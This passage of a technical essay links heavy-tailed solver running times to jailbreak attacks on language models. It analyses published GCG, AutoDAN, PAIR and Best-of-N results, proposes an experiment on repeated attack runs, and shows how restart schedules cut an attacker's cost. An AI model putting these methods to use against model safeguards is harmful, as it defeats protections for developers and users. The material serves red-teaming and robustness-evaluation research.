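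A power law follows if deeper traps become exponentially rarer but exponentially more expensive. Let the probability that a run falls into a dead subtree at least $i$ levels deep be $p^i$, with $p$ below 1. If each level offers $b$ options, a subtree of depth $i$ costs about $b^i$ steps to search. The chance that a run costs at least $x = b^i$ steps is then $p^i$. Since $i = \ln x/\ln b$,

$$P(T \ge x) = p^{\ln x/\ln b} = x^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln b}.$$

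If $p = 1/2$ and $b = 4$, each extra level halves the probability and quadruples the number of steps, so $\alpha = \ln 2/\ln 4 = 1/2$. Half of all runs meet no trap and take a single step. About 3% take at least 1,024 steps, and one in 1,024 takes at least a million. Runs that stop at depth $i$ have probability $\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-i}$ and take $4^i$ steps, so they add $\tfrac12\cdot 2^i$ to the mean. Each level adds twice as much as the previous one, so the mean is infinite. In general, the mean is finite only if $pb < 1$, which means that the probability of reaching a level falls faster than the number of steps grows.

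Chen, Gomes and Selman (2001), in *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search*, analysed abstract search trees that produce heavy tails. Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, then tested the explanation on real searches. They ran backtracking solvers to completion at least 10,000 times on each of many small random problems, and recorded the depth of each dead subtree and the work spent searching it. For one problem, the exponent predicted from these records was 0.26, and the exponent estimated from the running times was 0.27. For another, the two figures were 0.439 and 0.443. In this second problem, each extra level of depth multiplied the work by 4.0 and the frequency by about 0.54, so it closely resembles the worked example.

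The heavy tails disappeared as the problems became more tightly constrained. In one family, with 17 variables and eight possible values for each, this happened when the constraints ruled out roughly 9% of the possible pairs of values. Beyond this point, nearly all runs were long, and the tail dropped steeply. Typical runs were far shorter on loosely constrained problems, but the longest runs on some of them were longer than any on the tightly constrained ones. With few constraints, the solver gets few early signs that a subtree contains no solution, so it has to search most of it. More efficient solvers had heavy tails up to a higher level of constraint.

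Searches guided by neural networks can also have heavy-tailed running times. In *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022) used a neural network to guide a search through Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. They added slight randomness to the network's guidance and ran the search repeatedly on the same puzzle. On some puzzles, most runs were short and a few were extremely long. On some very hard puzzles, most runs failed to finish in the time allowed, but an occasional run finished quickly. The researchers attribute the quick runs to good guidance from the network, which let the search skip enormous subtrees.

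### Power law or lognormal

The usual first check for a power law is to plot the survival function on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line, whose slope is $-\alpha$. An exponential tail gets steadily steeper on the same plot. The two timetabling figures give a rough estimate of the slope. The unfinished share fell from 20% to 5%, a factor of four, while the number of backtracks rose a thousandfold, so $\alpha$ is about $\ln 4/\ln 1000$, or 0.20.

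The Hill estimator uses all the long runs instead of two points. Choose a cutoff $u$ and keep only the runs longer than $u$. If they follow a power law, then

$$P\big(\ln(T/u) > s \mid T > u\big) = \frac{(ue^s)^{-\alpha}}{u^{-\alpha}} = e^{-\alpha s},$$

so $\ln(T/u)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The estimate of $\alpha$ is therefore one divided by the average of $\ln(T/u)$. Gomes, Selman and colleagues had to adapt this because they usually stopped runs at a million backtracks. With $r$ finished runs above the cutoff and $c$ unfinished ones, their estimate is

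$$\hat\alpha = \frac{r}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \ln(T_j/u) + c\,\ln(T_{\max}/u)},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the longest finished run. Leaving out the unfinished runs would make $\hat\alpha$ too large and the tail look too light.

Their eight estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, all in the range where the mean is infinite. The estimate for the timetabling problem was 0.22, close to the rough slope. The exponent also depended on the solver. On the same logistics problem, it was 0.36 for Satz and 0.67 for Relsat, which analyses its dead ends to decide how far back to jump.

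The method's weak point is the choice of cutoff. A low cutoff includes runs that don't belong to the tail, while a high one leaves few runs to average. If the tail isn't a power law, the estimate changes steadily as the cutoff moves. Suppose running times are lognormal and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 3. In a very large sample, the Hill estimate is 0.53 from the longest 30% of runs, 0.70 from the longest 10%, 0.98 from the longest 1% and 1.20 from the longest 0.1%. The first estimate would suggest an infinite mean, but the true mean is about 90 times the median.

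Gomes, Selman and colleagues based each estimate on roughly the longest 30% of runs in the sample and reported no other cutoff. Their standard errors, such as 0.009 for the Latin square with 11 rows, account for the limited number of runs but not for the choice of cutoff. A better check is to repeat the estimate over a range of cutoffs and look for an interval where it barely changes.

A more direct test compares how well the power law and other distributions fit the same runs. The researcher fits each distribution to the runs above the cutoff and calculates its likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) it assigns to the data. A finished run contributes the density at its length, and a run stopped at limit $L$ contributes $S(L)$. If the power law's log-likelihood is higher than the lognormal's by more than chance could explain, the data support the power law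 over the lognormal. Gomes, Selman and colleagues did not make this comparison for their heavy-tailed problems. Their straight plots and low exponents rule out an exponential tail, but not a very wide lognormal.

For some of these problems, it hardly matters which distribution is right. A lognormal can also fit both timetabling figures, with 20% of runs unfinished at 1,000 backtracks and 5% at a million. Its mean would be finite, but around eight quadrillion backtracks.

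### Local search

Local-search solvers, by contrast, start with a random value for every variable and keep changing one variable at a time, so an early choice doesn't commit them to a subtree. When Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a local-search solver called Walksat on their logistics problem, the survival curve bent sharply downwards. They concluded that the running times had no heavy tail, but they use the term only for power laws with $\alpha$ below 2. A lognormal, which is heavy-tailed in the wider sense, also gives a curve that bends downwards, so the plot makes a power law unlikely but doesn't rule out other heavy tails.

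Later researchers fitted specific distributions to the running times of local search solvers. One common choice is the Weibull distribution, with $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, which is heavy-tailed in the wider sense if $k$ is below 1 and exponential if $k = 1$. Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, ran the solver ProbSAT 300 times on each of 1,632 random logical formulas. A Weibull distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 93.7% of the formulas, a lognormal on 78.0%, and the generalised Pareto distribution, a family that includes power laws, on 85%, so more than one distribution was acceptable on most formulas. A plain exponential passed on 52%, or on 68% with an allowance for a minimum running time, so for at least half the formulas the data are consistent with a constant hazard.

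Lorenz and Nickerl used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the measured and fitted shares of finished runs. With 300 runs, it normally detects only gaps of about eight percentage points or more, so a fit can pass even if it is badly wrong about the slowest 5% of runs. Wörz and Lorenz (2021), in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, criticise the test for this reason. If the true chance of an extreme run is 0.01% and the fit puts it at 0.1%, the gap is only 0.09 percentage points, but the fit is wrong by a factor of ten. Lorenz and Nickerl also chose the best distribution by its score on this test rather than its likelihood, so their results don't settle the shape of the tail.

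Wörz and Lorenz used a test that is more sensitive to the tails, but they applied it to average running times across different versions of a formula. For each formula, they made 5,000 logically equivalent versions by adding redundant conditions, solved each version 100 times and averaged the 100 running times. A lognormal distribution fit these averages very well. The test rejected it for only 5 of 230 formulas with a simple random-walk solver, and for 7 of 55 with ProbSAT. Where the fit failed in the upper tail, the measured tail was usually heavier than the lognormal's. These results show that the wording of a problem can change its difficulty a great deal, but they don't show how much running times vary on one fixed wording, because averaging removes most of that variation.

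Most modern solvers combine backtracking with learning, adding a new condition to the problem after each dead end. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) reviews earlier work reporting that the distribution of these solvers' running times can have several peaks and is described well by a mixture of Weibull distributions. The evidence for a power law across repeated runs is therefore strongest for backtracking solvers that can get stuck in a subtree with no solution, and it doesn't extend to randomised search in general.

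### Why the power law is temporary

No solver's running time on a finite problem can follow a power law at arbitrarily long times. A backtracking solver never searches the same part of the tree twice, so it must finish once it has covered the whole tree. Gomes, Selman and colleagues accept that the tails they report are truncated, but argue that a power law is still a good approximation because it holds over several orders of magnitude and the full tree grows exponentially with problem size, so a search seldom gets near the end.

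Jia and Moore likewise expect a cutoff in graph colouring. From experiments, they conjecture that the probability of exactly $t$ backtracks is proportional to $1/t$ up to a limit that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The limit is necessary because probabilities must add up to 1, and the sum of $1/t$ over all $t$ is infinite.

Local search can revisit old guesses, so its running time has no maximum, but its tail also eventually becomes exponential. Consider a random-walk solver on a solvable formula with $n$ variables, where each condition involves three of them. At each step, the solver picks a violated condition and changes one of its variables at random. At least one of the three differs from its value in a given solution, so the step has at least a one-in-three chance of bringing the guess closer to that solution. From any position, the solver therefore has at least a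 $3^{-n}$ chance of succeeding within $n$ steps. The probability that it is still running after $m$ blocks of $n$ steps is at most $(1-3^{-n})^m$, which falls exponentially with $m$. For $n = 100$, though, this bound has no practical effect until after more than $10^{47}$ steps.

Measurements may not show whether a tail has an upper limit. When Lorenz and Wörz reanalysed their averages for reworded formulas, they fitted the Johnson SB distribution, which has a fixed upper limit. It did about as well as the lognormal, which has no limit. The test rejected Johnson SB for 4 of the 230 formulas and the lognormal for 5. As problems grow, the limit rises and the two distributions become almost identical.

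A bounded tail has a finite mean, but the mean can still be a useless guide to a typical run. In the example with $p = 1/2$ and $b = 4$, suppose no trap can be deeper than 20 levels. Half the runs still take one step, while the mean is about 1.6 million steps. About one run in a million reaches the deepest level, and these runs account for two thirds of the mean. A sample of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing none of them.

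## Whether repeated attack runs on one request behave the same way

A solver can finish a problem in one step on one run and need a million steps on the next. Attacks on AI models may vary in the same way, but we can't tell from published studies because they rarely report the lengths of many separate runs on the same request. In theory, an attack that makes independent attempts can't have heavy-tailed run lengths on a single request, but an attack that builds on its own earlier attempts could.

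### Independent attempts

A heavy tail requires a hazard that falls towards zero as failures accumulate. Independent attempts on one request have a constant hazard $\theta$, so the probability that the first $t$ attempts all fail is $S(t) = (1-\theta)^t$, which decays exponentially however small $\theta$ is. This applies to Best-of-N jailbreaking, which draws a fresh random alteration for every attempt.

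Even if every attempt has the same chance of success, the number of attempts needed varies a lot between runs. If the mean is 1,000 attempts, one run in 20 succeeds within about 50 attempts and one in 20 takes more than about 3,000. A 60-fold difference between two runs on the same request is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail.

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues compared times-to-success for the same request across runs. The times often spanned several orders of magnitude, but the runs differed in target model, sampling temperature and medium (text, images or audio). In a cleaner comparison, they repeated the text attack on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds. The rank correlations between runs were 0.78 and 0.86, so mostly the same requests were hard each time.

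Luck alone could lower the correlations between runs to about this size. If attempts are independent, the natural logarithm of the number of attempts needed to succeed on a hard request has a variance of about 1.6. The attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini (54% after 50 attempts, 95% after 10,000) suggest a total variance of roughly 7 across all requests. Luck then accounts for about a quarter of the variance and differences between requests account for the rest, which implies a correlation of about 0.8.

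Repeated attempts are independent draws only if something in them is random. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which part of the data came from a fixed prompt and a target with no randomness, so the many recorded responses were copies of a single attempt. In such data, an attack on a request succeeds on the first attempt or never. Everything was then rerun with the target's randomness turned on, after which 97% to 100% of the responses to each request in the main tests were distinct. The paper recommends counting distinct responses per request.

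### How memory could produce a heavy tail

Suppose a run commits early to some approach, such as a persona or a line of argument, and each later step succeeds with a probability $Q$ that depends on that approach. If the attack chose a new approach at every step, the survival function would be $(1-E[Q])^t$, which is exponential. If it keeps the first approach for the whole run, the survival function is

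$$S(t) = E\big[(1-Q)^t\big].$$

This is the earlier formula for a pool of unequal requests, with runs in place of requests. If $Q$ follows the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution from that example, then on the same request, an attacker who keeps choosing new approaches has a 99% chance of success within 49 steps, while an attacker who sticks to one approach needs about 370,000 steps for the same chance.

Real attacks could get stuck in several ways. An optimiser such as GCG makes small changes to a suffix (a string of text added to the request) and continues from the best-scoring version. The score measures how likely the target is to begin its answer with agreement. A run can reach a suffix that scores fairly well but doesn't work, and that few small changes improve. In a rewriting loop such as PAIR, the attacker model might keep producing variations on one failed idea. In a conversation, earlier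 refusals stay in the text the target reads and might make the next refusal more likely. The last two are conjectures, but all three would resemble the solver's dead subtree, where all the search after one early mistake is wasted.

Searches with memory other than backtracking solvers have also shown such tails. *Grammatical Evolution with Restarts for Fast Fractal Generation* (2008) reports heavy-tailed running times for an evolutionary search for fractals, though it leaves open whether this problem is typical. Some jailbreak attacks, including AutoDAN, are also evolutionary searches.

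Building on earlier steps can also help an attacker. If an optimiser makes steady progress, the chance that its next step succeeds rises throughout the run, so very long runs are rarer than they would be if that chance stayed constant.

### What published runs show

In *Functional Homotopy* (2025), Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues ran several attacks on 200 requests and recorded success rates after 500 and 1,000 steps. The last column below shows what the rate at 1,000 steps would have been if every request had the same constant chance of success per step.

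| Attack and target | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps | Constant chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama-2 7B | 53.5% | 61.5% | 78.4% |
| GCG, Llama-2 7B | 53.5% | 63.5% | 78.4% |
| Random substitution, Llama-2 7B | 28.0% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-3 8B | 17.0% | 19.5% | 31.1% |
| GCG, Llama-3 8B | 44.5% | 59.0% | 69.2% |
| Random substitution, Llama-3 8B | 33.5% | 47.0% | 55.8% |

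All six attacks slowed down. AutoDAN on Llama-3 slowed the most, breaking 34 requests in the first 500 steps and only five more in the next 500. A constant chance of success would have given 28 in those later steps. The researchers attribute the slowdown to a lack of diversity in AutoDAN's prompts, which all descend from a hand-written set. But these figures pool all the requests, so the slowdown could come from hard requests, stalled runs or both.

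The researchers' own method first attacks weakened copies of the target and then carries the suffixes over to the real one. On Llama-2, it broke 99.5% of the requests within 1,000 steps. Almost every request that GCG failed on was therefore breakable, and GCG had missed a suffix that existed. A second GCG run might have found one, or might have failed again. On Llama-3, the new method broke 76.5% of requests. A constant hazard would have predicted 70.8%, based on the first 500 steps, so the hazard probably rose.

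*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) found that the starting point made a similar difference. Its random search changes a suffix at random and keeps the change only if the score improves. On Llama-2 7B, the search succeeded on 25 of 50 requests from the default start, and on all 50 when it started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. With such a start on Llama-3 8B, most requests took fewer than 200 steps and fewer than 10% took 4,000. These figures show a wide spread across requests, but not how much repeated runs on the same request vary.

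For comparison, one cited attack based on persuasive rewording broke 46% of requests with one run each and 92% with ten. Many requests that withstood one run must therefore have been broken by another. Chance alone would also produce this pattern, so the result doesn't show that any run was stuck.

Evidence of stalling comes from Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*. They gave suffix optimisers a fixed budget of 500 updates and varied how many separate runs shared it at the start. Several short runs, with further updates for the most promising ones, generally did better than a single run, and about ten often worked best. This is what one would expect if long runs stall. But each suffix had to work for 20 training requests at once, so the experiment doesn't measure time-to-success on any one request. The spread between full runs was small in the main results, at about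 one percentage point for GCG on Llama-2, though only three runs went into it. (A caption in the paper's appendix also describes the standard deviations there as placeholders.)

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, came closer to the right experiment. They ran GCG, PAIR and a template attack with ten seeds on each of 200 requests, but stopped after ten steps and reported averages. The averages were steady, usually to within two or three percentage points, but the outcomes for individual requests could still have varied widely between runs. Even if an attack had a 50% chance of succeeding in each run on every request, its overall success rate would vary by only about 3.5 points from one seed to the next. The records of individual runs could be used to count how often an attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others on the same request, though ten steps is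 too short to show a tail.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) also uses repeated GCG runs on single requests, with specific seeds, but for a different purpose. It reports how well the suffixes work on other requests and what happens inside the model.

### What a plateau can mean

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four kinds of attack by the number of arithmetic operations they use: optimisation, self-refinement (in which the attack rewrites its own prompts), selection among random samples, and genetic search. Prompting attacks typically achieved more than optimisation with the same computation, and misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harmful content.

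They fitted the success scores with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its usual form it is

$$s(C) = L\,(1-e^{-C/c}),$$

where $C$ is the computation spent, $L$ the plateau and $c$ the scale on which the curve approaches it. If $s$ is a success rate and $L$ is below 1, a literal reading is that a share $1-L$ of searches never succeeds and the others have an exponential tail.

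But a plateau in the data can also come from searches that succeed very late. Suppose 60% of runs on a request have a 2% chance of success per step. The other 40% might either never succeed or have a 0.01% chance per step. After 300 steps, the success rate is 59.9% in the first case and 61.0% in the second, a gap too small to detect with 200 runs. After 10,000 steps, the rates are 60% and 85%. The median number of steps to success is just under 90 in both cases, but the mean is infinite in the first and about 4,000 in the second.

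A good fit over the tested range can't show which of these versions is correct. It can't rule out a power law either, since a slowly rising power-law curve can look almost flat near the end of a test. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on a small open model and tried them on a larger one. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off at about 15%. They concluded that the suffixes' quality and the target's robustness set this ceiling, and that more computation wouldn't raise it. They may be right, but their curve ends at ten steps, while GCG often runs for hundreds.

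How runs are stopped and judged can also create a plateau. In the Best-of-N experiments, the search on a request stopped when the automated judge reported a success. Human reviewers later overturned some of these successes, and those requests then counted as unbroken even though the search had ended early. Hughes and colleagues say this made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off and wrongly suggested a limit.

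Low step caps also censor any search that would have succeeded later. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives every method 300 steps for a fair comparison, although the defaults for three of them are 500, 1,000 and 2,000. In the earlier table, GCG broke another 10% to 15% of the requests between steps 500 and 1,000.

### Hazard during a conversation

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how the hazard changes over a conversation, though for a different kind of failure. The study analysed 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model answered correctly. Up to eight scripted replies then challenged the answer, for example by asking whether the model was sure or claiming that an expert disagreed. The study counted the first wrong answer as the event and treated conversations without one by the eighth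 turn as censored.

They describe the risk as accelerating, partly because models that assume a particular hazard shape, such as the Weibull, predicted failures more accurately than a Cox model. That is indirect evidence, since a Cox model leaves the basic shape of the hazard free and could also fit a rising one. They don't report the Weibull shape parameter, which would show directly whether the risk rises or falls.

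Their test of an early-warning system gives clearer evidence. Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 ended in a wrong answer, on average at turn 5.7. With a constant hazard and the same number of failures, the average would have been about turn 3.9, so the hazard probably rose as the conversations went on.

A sudden change of subject between prompts raised the risk sharply, while a large total change over the conversation appeared to protect the model. The second finding is doubtful because total change accumulates with every turn, so longer conversations tend to have more of it whether or not it protects the model. The paper also reports that conversations with the most accumulated change failed earliest, which seems to contradict the second finding.

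A heavy tail requires a falling hazard, but here the hazard rises. However, giving up a correct answer under pressure differs from complying with a harmful request, and a model might yield on facts while becoming firmer in its refusals. The replies also followed a script instead of adapting to the model's answers, and eight turns are too few to show what happens in a long search.

### The missing experiment

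A direct test would repeat whole runs many times on each request. It could use 20 requests, with 500 runs per request and a cap of 10,000 steps per run. A pilot would select requests with a median time-to-success of around 100 steps, plus a few that the pilot didn't break. The main test would then use new runs. The target should be an open model on the tester's own hardware, because a commercial service may change during the test. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo's output probabilities varied between identical queries, even with a fixed seed and no sampling randomness.

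Every run needs fresh random choices throughout and must not reuse a suffix from an earlier success, since that would make the runs dependent. The test should cover a suffix optimiser, random search, a rewriting loop and a multi-turn attack. Best-of-N would serve as a control because its hazard must be constant on each request, so a heavy tail there would mean the set-up is faulty.

If the judge wrongly accepts one failed response in 1,000, nearly every run will appear to succeed within a few thousand steps, and a real heavy tail will look exponential. A second, stricter judge should therefore check each apparent success before the run stops. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating the evaluation that guides an attack from the one that reports its result, and recording the outcome for each request. Here the tester would record the stopping step and final status of every run.

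For a request with a median of 100 steps, the possible explanations predict very different numbers of unfinished runs out of 500.

| Behaviour on the request | Unfinished at 1,000 steps | Unfinished at 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance per step | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Power law, $\alpha = 0.5$ | about 79 | about 25 |
| 15% of runs stuck for good | about 75 | about 75 |

The main plot would show a survival function for each request. With only the vertical axis logarithmic, a constant hazard gives a straight line and a rising hazard gives a curve that bends downwards. A power law gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The tester would then fit exponential, Weibull, lognormal and power-law distributions to all the runs, including unfinished ones, compare their likelihoods, and check that the Hill estimate of $\alpha$ is stable over a range of cutoffs.

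The test would support a heavy tail within requests if, on several individual requests, the hazard kept falling as the number of steps grew at least a hundredfold, while the control's hazard stayed constant. If each request's curve were exponential or fell faster, and only the pooled curve had a heavy tail, differences in difficulty between requests would explain that tail. A curve that fell and then stayed level up to the cap would suggest that some runs were stuck, though some of those might still succeed with more steps. With 500 runs per request, the test could show that a tail is heavier than exponential but might not distinguish a power law from a wide lognormal.

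The computation is manageable for a small model. On Llama-3 8B, 4,000 steps of random search took Andriushchenko and colleagues 20.9 minutes on one A100 processor. At that speed, 10,000 runs with a median of 100 steps would take about 125 processor-hours if the hazard were constant and about 850 if the times followed the power law in the table, not counting the time needed for judging. Image classifiers would take even less computation, since a query needs no long response, and random search already works as an attack on them. A tester could do thousands of runs on a single image, but would have to record the query count for every run, because an average over many images would again mix hard images with unlucky runs.

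## Restarts: when abandoning a run lowers the attacker's cost

If repeated runs on one request vary widely in length, an attacker doesn't have to finish the long ones. A restart abandons a run and begins again with new random choices. This discards the run's progress, so it helps only if a fresh run has better prospects than the current one.

### The cost of a fixed cutoff

Suppose the attacker stops every run after $c$ steps and starts again, until one run succeeds. Let $C$ be the expected total number of steps. The first run takes $\min(T,c)$ steps. With probability $P(T>c)$ it fails, and the attacker is back at the beginning with an expected $C$ steps still to go. So $C = E[\min(T,c)] + P(T>c)\,C$, which gives

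$$C = \frac{E[\min(T,c)]}{P(T\le c)}.$$

The expected cost is the average length of a capped run divided by the chance that a capped run succeeds.

Suppose each run of an attack succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise at step 10,000. Without restarts, the mean number of steps to success is $0.2\times 10 + 0.8\times 10{,}000 = 8{,}002$. If the attacker restarts any run that hasn't succeeded by step 10, one run in five succeeds, so the mean falls to $10/0.2 = 50$. Within a budget of 100 steps, a single run succeeds 20% of the time, while at least one of ten 10-step runs succeeds $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, of the time.

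A badly chosen cutoff can be worse for the attacker than none. With a cutoff of 9 steps, no run ever succeeds. With a cutoff of 100, the mean is 410 steps, still far fewer than without a cutoff. With a cutoff of 5,000, the mean is 20,010, because the attacker repeatedly gets halfway through a long run and abandons it before it succeeds.

If each new run also takes $b$ steps to set up, the numerator increases by $b$. With 40 set-up steps per run, the best mean in the example would rise from 50 to 250.

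### The hazard condition

Both parts of the formula can be written with the survival function and the hazard:

$$C = \frac{S(0)+S(1)+\cdots+S(c-1)}{h(1)S(0)+h(2)S(1)+\cdots+h(c)S(c-1)}.$$

If an attacker restarts after every $c$ unsuccessful steps, the expected number of steps to success is one divided by the average hazard over the first $c$ steps, with each step weighted by the chance that a run reaches it. If the hazard is constant, the average is the same for every cutoff, so restarts make no difference. Restarts help if the hazard falls from step to step, because longer runs lower the average, and they hurt if it rises. If the hazard rises at first and falls later, the best cutoff is roughly where it drops below its average so far.

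Restarts can help even without a heavy tail. In the example, no run takes more than 10,000 steps, yet restarts cut the mean 160-fold. Lorenz and Wörz proved that restarts also help for essentially every long-tailed distribution. They call a distribution long-tailed if, for any fixed $y$, the ratio $P(T>t+y)/P(T>t)$ approaches 1 as $t$ grows. This means that a run that has already lasted very long will almost certainly last another $y$ steps. If the hazard has a limit, the distribution is long-tailed exactly when that limit is zero.

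Their theorem requires either that the mean is infinite or that the hazard and $t^2$ times the density both have limits. They know of no named continuous long-tailed distribution that fails this requirement. If the mean is a finite number $m$, restarting helps because the hazard eventually stays below $1/m$. From then on, a run needs more than $m$ further steps on average, while a fresh run needs only $m$. If the mean is infinite, restarting at any cutoff by which some runs finish lowers it to a finite value.

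The theorem guarantees a useful cutoff but doesn't say where it is or how much it saves. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives a condition for any particular cutoff. When the mean is finite, the condition amounts to

$$\frac{E[\min(T,c)]}{E[T]} < P(T\le c).$$

Suppose a cutoff leaves 60% of runs successful. It lowers the total cost only if capped runs take less than 60% as long, on average, as uncapped ones. (Lorenz states this with the Lorenz curve, a measure of income inequality that a different Lorenz invented.)

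Half of all runs finish by the median, so an attacker who restarts there needs, on average, at most twice the median number of steps. Restarts therefore help whenever the mean is more than twice the median. This test is quicker, but it misses some cases where restarts help, including the example above, whose median is 10,000 steps.

Lorenz also works out when restarts help for the standard distributions. For the Weibull, they always help if the shape parameter $k$ is below 1, where the hazard falls over time. They make no difference at $k=1$ and always hurt above it. For the lognormal, some cutoff always helps, but the gain depends heavily on the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the running time. If it is 1, the best cutoff lowers the mean by only about 11%. If it is 3, the best cutoff lowers the mean from 90 times the original median to less than a tenth of that median, but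 the cutoff has to be roughly one three-thousandth of the median. When the standard deviation is small, a badly chosen cutoff can raise the mean substantially. At 0.7, restarting at the point where a tenth of runs have finished triples it.

### When the distribution is unknown

An attacker usually doesn't know the distribution of running times in advance. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman solved this problem in 1993 with a fixed sequence of run lengths:

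$$1,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,4,\,\ldots$$

Whenever the search completes two runs of one length, it follows them with a run of twice that length. The next seven runs therefore repeat the first seven, and the fifteenth run has length 8. After the first seven runs, it has spent four steps on runs of length 1, four on runs of length 2 and four on the run of length 4. This even split continues as the sequence grows, so a fair share of the total work goes to runs of about the right length, whatever the right cutoff is. The number of different lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total work.

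The sequence therefore takes at most a constant times $M\log M$ steps on average, where $M$ is the average for the best possible strategy. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that this bound is tight in the worst case. In the example with successes at step 10 or step 10,000, the sequence takes about 325 steps on average. That is six or seven times as many as with the best cutoff, but only 4% as many as without restarts.

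Gomes and colleagues found that the sequence often converged too slowly in practice. They point out that its analysis assumes unlimited time and no knowledge of the problem. But a user who has solved similar problems usually knows something about good cutoffs. One alternative is to multiply the run length by a fixed factor at each restart, which reaches long runs sooner.

### Gains and losses in solvers

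In the heavy-tailed solvers described earlier, a wrong early choice can trap a run for a very long time, and a restart has a good chance of avoiding the trap. On a Latin square with 20 rows and 5% of its cells filled, Gomes and colleagues found that about 70% of runs without restarts had failed after 300 backtracks. When the solver restarted every four backtracks, it failed only about 0.01% of the time within the same total. This implies that each run of four backtracks succeeded about 12% of the time.

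They also tried a range of cutoffs on their logistics problem. When few runs succeed, nearly every run lasts until the cutoff, so the cost formula reduces to the cutoff divided by the success rate. The measured means, each from 100 trials, are close to that estimate except at the longest cutoff, where a third of the runs finish early.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Cutoff divided by success rate | Measured mean cost |
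|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 133,000 | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,000 | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,800 | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,300 | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,900 | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 400,000 | 307,550 |

Extending a run from 32 to 250 backtracks raised its success rate by less than half a percentage point, so the extra work was mostly wasted.

With restarts, the average time to solve this problem fell from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. A circuit design problem that the ordinary solver hadn't finished in 24 hours took an average of 165 seconds with restarts. On a block-stacking problem with no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23. The averages with restarts leave out the work of finding a good cutoff, and they are compared with a single deterministic run, which may have been unlucky.

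Restarts also remove the heavy tail. A restarted search lasts more than $s$ steps only if its first $\lfloor s/c\rfloor$ runs of $c$ steps all fail, so the probability that it lasts that long is at most $P(T>c)^{\lfloor s/c\rfloor}$. This bound falls exponentially in $s$, however heavy the original tail was.

A restart strategy can rely on runs that almost never succeed. In *Boosting search by rare events*, Montanari and Zecchina studied a backtracking solver that has to mark a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches a marked point. On hard networks with $N$ points, a typical run takes time exponential in $N$. If a run of length $e^{N\tau}$ succeeds with probability $e^{-N\psi(\tau)}$, the total time with restarts is about $e^{N(\tau+\psi(\tau))}$, so the best cutoff minimises $\tau+\psi(\tau)$. For this problem the minimum was at $\tau=0$, which means that the length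 of the best runs grows more slowly than exponentially, though the solver needs exponentially many of them. The calculation assumes that separate runs soon become unrelated, which isn't guaranteed for an attacker model that tends to open with the same idea.

Restarts gave only small gains for the local-search solver ProbSAT, whose running times on many formulas fit a constant hazard. Lorenz and Nickerl estimated that the best cutoff for each formula would make the solver 1.39 times as fast on average. That figure is probably too high, since they chose each cutoff and measured its benefit on the same 300 runs. When they used machine learning to predict cutoffs for new formulas, the speedup was 1.06 overall and more than 1.21 on the hard formulas. An earlier version of the solver used cutoffs of 10 million and 100 million steps for every formula, which were several orders of magnitude too short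 for some.

Restarts can also make a solver slower. Pesant, Quimper and Zanarini (2014), in *Counting-Based Search*, tested four rules for guiding a backtracking search on eight kinds of problem, with and without restarts. On a staff rostering problem, restarts helped enough for one of the rules to solve every instance easily. But all four rules did worse with restarts on the Market Split Problem, which asks for a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies several exact sums at once. The researchers had tuned the scale of the restart schedule separately for each rule and type of problem, so a poorly chosen cutoff is unlikely to explain the worse results.

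A rising hazard is a more likely one. Suppose a solver checks $N$ equally likely possibilities without repeats, and only one is correct. Each failure makes the next check more likely to succeed, and the mean is $(N+1)/2$ checks. If the solver restarts after every $c$ checks in a fresh random order, it loses its record of what it has ruled out, and the mean rises to $N-(c-1)/2$. With short runs, that is nearly twice as many checks.

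### What restarts can do for an attacker

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, each attempt at a given request has the same chance of success no matter how many have already failed, so restarting gains nothing. For an attack that builds on earlier attempts, the gain from restarting depends on whether some runs get stuck.

Restarts can't remove a tail that comes from hard requests. With a fixed cutoff, let $q_i$ be the chance that one run on request $i$ succeeds. After $n$ runs on every request, the share of requests still unbroken is the average of $(1-q_i)^n$. This is the earlier formula for unequal requests, with whole runs in place of single attempts. If enough of the $q_i$ are close to zero, the pool still follows a power law, even though the exponential bound holds for each request separately.

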